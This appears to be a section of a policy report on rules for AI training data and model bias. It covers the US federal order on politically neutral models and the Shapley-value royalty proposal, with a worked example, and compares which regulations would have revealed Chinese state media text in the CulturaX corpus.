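In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes being historically accurate and acknowledging uncertainty, and it must be politically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

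The order mainly concerns outputs. Companies can show compliance by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or test results, and agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. The government enforces the principles through its contracts. If it cancels a contract because a company violated the principles and didn't fix the problem, the company may have to pay for removing the model.

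The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must provide basic documentation, such as a description of the model or its data, and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies that want more can ask about pretraining, post-training and tests for bias. The guidance gives agencies some information about the training data but no right to inspect it.

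The ban on *intentional* bias may not cover bias that a model picks up from ordinary web pages. The principle of neutrality is broader, but the order sets no standard for measuring it. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to avoid, but gives no example from the political right. An agency could test for neutrality by having people from both political sides rate a model's answers, but it could also look only for bias that the government in power dislikes.

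### Paying authors according to their influence

None of these rules requires attribution. Hohensinner and colleagues suggest that developers could trace a bias to particular data and mark that data before the next training run, but copyright creates stronger pressure for attribution. In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose dividing royalties among copyright owners according to how much their works contributed to an output.

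They use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Let $v(S)$ measure how much more likely an output becomes when a developer trains the model on the works of a group of owners $S$. With $n$ owners, owner $i$ is credited with

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all owners. This is the average improvement that $i$'s works bring when the owners join in a random order. Suppose that A's works alone are worth 6, B's alone are worth 2, and both together are worth 7. A adds 6 if it joins first and 5 if it joins second, for an average of 5.5. B adds 2 or 1, for an average of 1.5. A therefore gets 79% of the royalty and B gets 21%.

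An exact calculation requires a separate model for every possible group of owners. That means four models for two owners but more than a million for 20, and a web corpus has millions of owners. A real scheme would have to use estimates, and existing attribution methods often give different results for which texts mattered. The scheme could also reward bias, since it would pay Chinese state newspapers for making a chatbot's answer more favourable to their government.

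### Which rule would have exposed the state media?

Suppose that a developer had trained a closed model on CulturaX, the corpus in which Waight and colleagues found Chinese state-coordinated text. The table shows whether each rule would have brought that text to light:

| Rule | Main requirement | Enforcement | Status in December 2026 | Acts on | Would it have revealed the state media? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
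| EU public summary | Publish sources and broad sizes | Fines by the Commission | In force for new models | Inputs | No |
| EU technical file | Give the AI Office details of data and bias checks on request | Fines by the Commission | In force for new models | Inputs | Possibly, if officials asked |
| EU Article 10 | Check data for high-risk systems | National regulators | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Inputs | Unlikely |
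| California's AB 2013 | Publish a high-level summary | Probably unfair competition law | In force, with an appeal pending | Inputs | No |
| China's measures and standard | Screen texts, test answers and satisfy regulators | Inspections and control over approval | In force | Inputs and outputs | No, because the text is acceptable |
| US federal order | Supply agencies with neutral models and documentation | Contract terms | Guidance in place for federal purchases | Mainly outputs | Only its effects, if an agency compared languages |
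| Shapley royalties | Pay owners according to influence | None | Proposal | Attribution | In principle, if anyone could calculate it |

The public summaries fail because developers can simply answer "Common Crawl" when asked where the text came from. The Commission could improve them by extending the list of domain names to public web datasets and requiring the number of tokens from each domain. A reader could then see how much text came from the People's Daily and how much from newspapers that the Chinese government doesn't control.

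Even this would reveal only part of the problem, because most of the copies in CulturaX were on sites whose names would not have seemed suspicious. The researchers found those copies because they could download the corpus and compare its text with known propaganda. None of these rules gives outsiders that access to a closed model's data.
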